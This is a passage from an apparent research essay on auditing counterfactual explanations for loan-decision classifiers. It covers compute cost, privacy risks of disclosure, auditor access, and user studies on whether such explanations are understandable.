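How long an audit takes depends mostly on the explainer. On a laptop, Kostrzewa and Zięba measured an average of 0.006 seconds per counterfactual for the Wachter search and 3.9 seconds for APΔS. The audit above runs each explainer 1,000 times, which would take about 6 seconds for the Wachter search and 65 minutes for APΔS. Furman and colleagues report average computing times from under 1 second to over 470 seconds, so some explainers would be slow to run 20 times on every input.

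An audit needs only a sample of applicants and one round of runs for each version of the classifier. Running the explainer 20 times for every customer is harder to justify. For a method like R, three runs with seeds chosen in advance would give most of the benefit. The retraining test requires training extra classifiers, but checking the existing counterfactuals on them takes very little time.

Disclosure is a more difficult problem, because counterfactuals reveal where the decision boundary lies. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Providing several varied counterfactuals for the same input makes a classifier easier to copy, and the distance to a counterfactual can sometimes reveal whether someone's record was in the training data. The risk of revealing training records varies a lot, and in several tests the attack did little better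 than guessing.

Secrecy also makes auditing harder. Hinns and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only the explanations can almost never tell whether the provider selected them. A sensible compromise is to give the auditor confidential access to the classifier, seeds and individual counterfactuals, and to publish only the summary figures. This would reduce the risk of copying but not remove it, because applicants would still receive their own counterfactuals.

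More information can also make an explanation harder to understand. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that counterfactual explanations generally lowered users' understanding of the information on the screen, although six participants called them helpful and easy to read. An explanation card adds several more sentences to read.

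Good scores don't guarantee that people will find an explanation useful either. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as plausibility and clarity. They compared the ratings with seven standard measures, including distance and the number of changed features. The correlations were generally weak and differed between datasets, and combining more measures didn't reliably improve predictions of the ratings. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only strong correlations, so it may have missed a moderate one between distance and the ratings. The participants also weren't judging decisions about themselves. A refused applicant might care more about how much she has to change.

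The full list of figures is therefore better suited to the auditor than to the applicant. The applicant's version can be limited to the recommended change, how far she can deviate from it, and whether the bank will honour it after an update.
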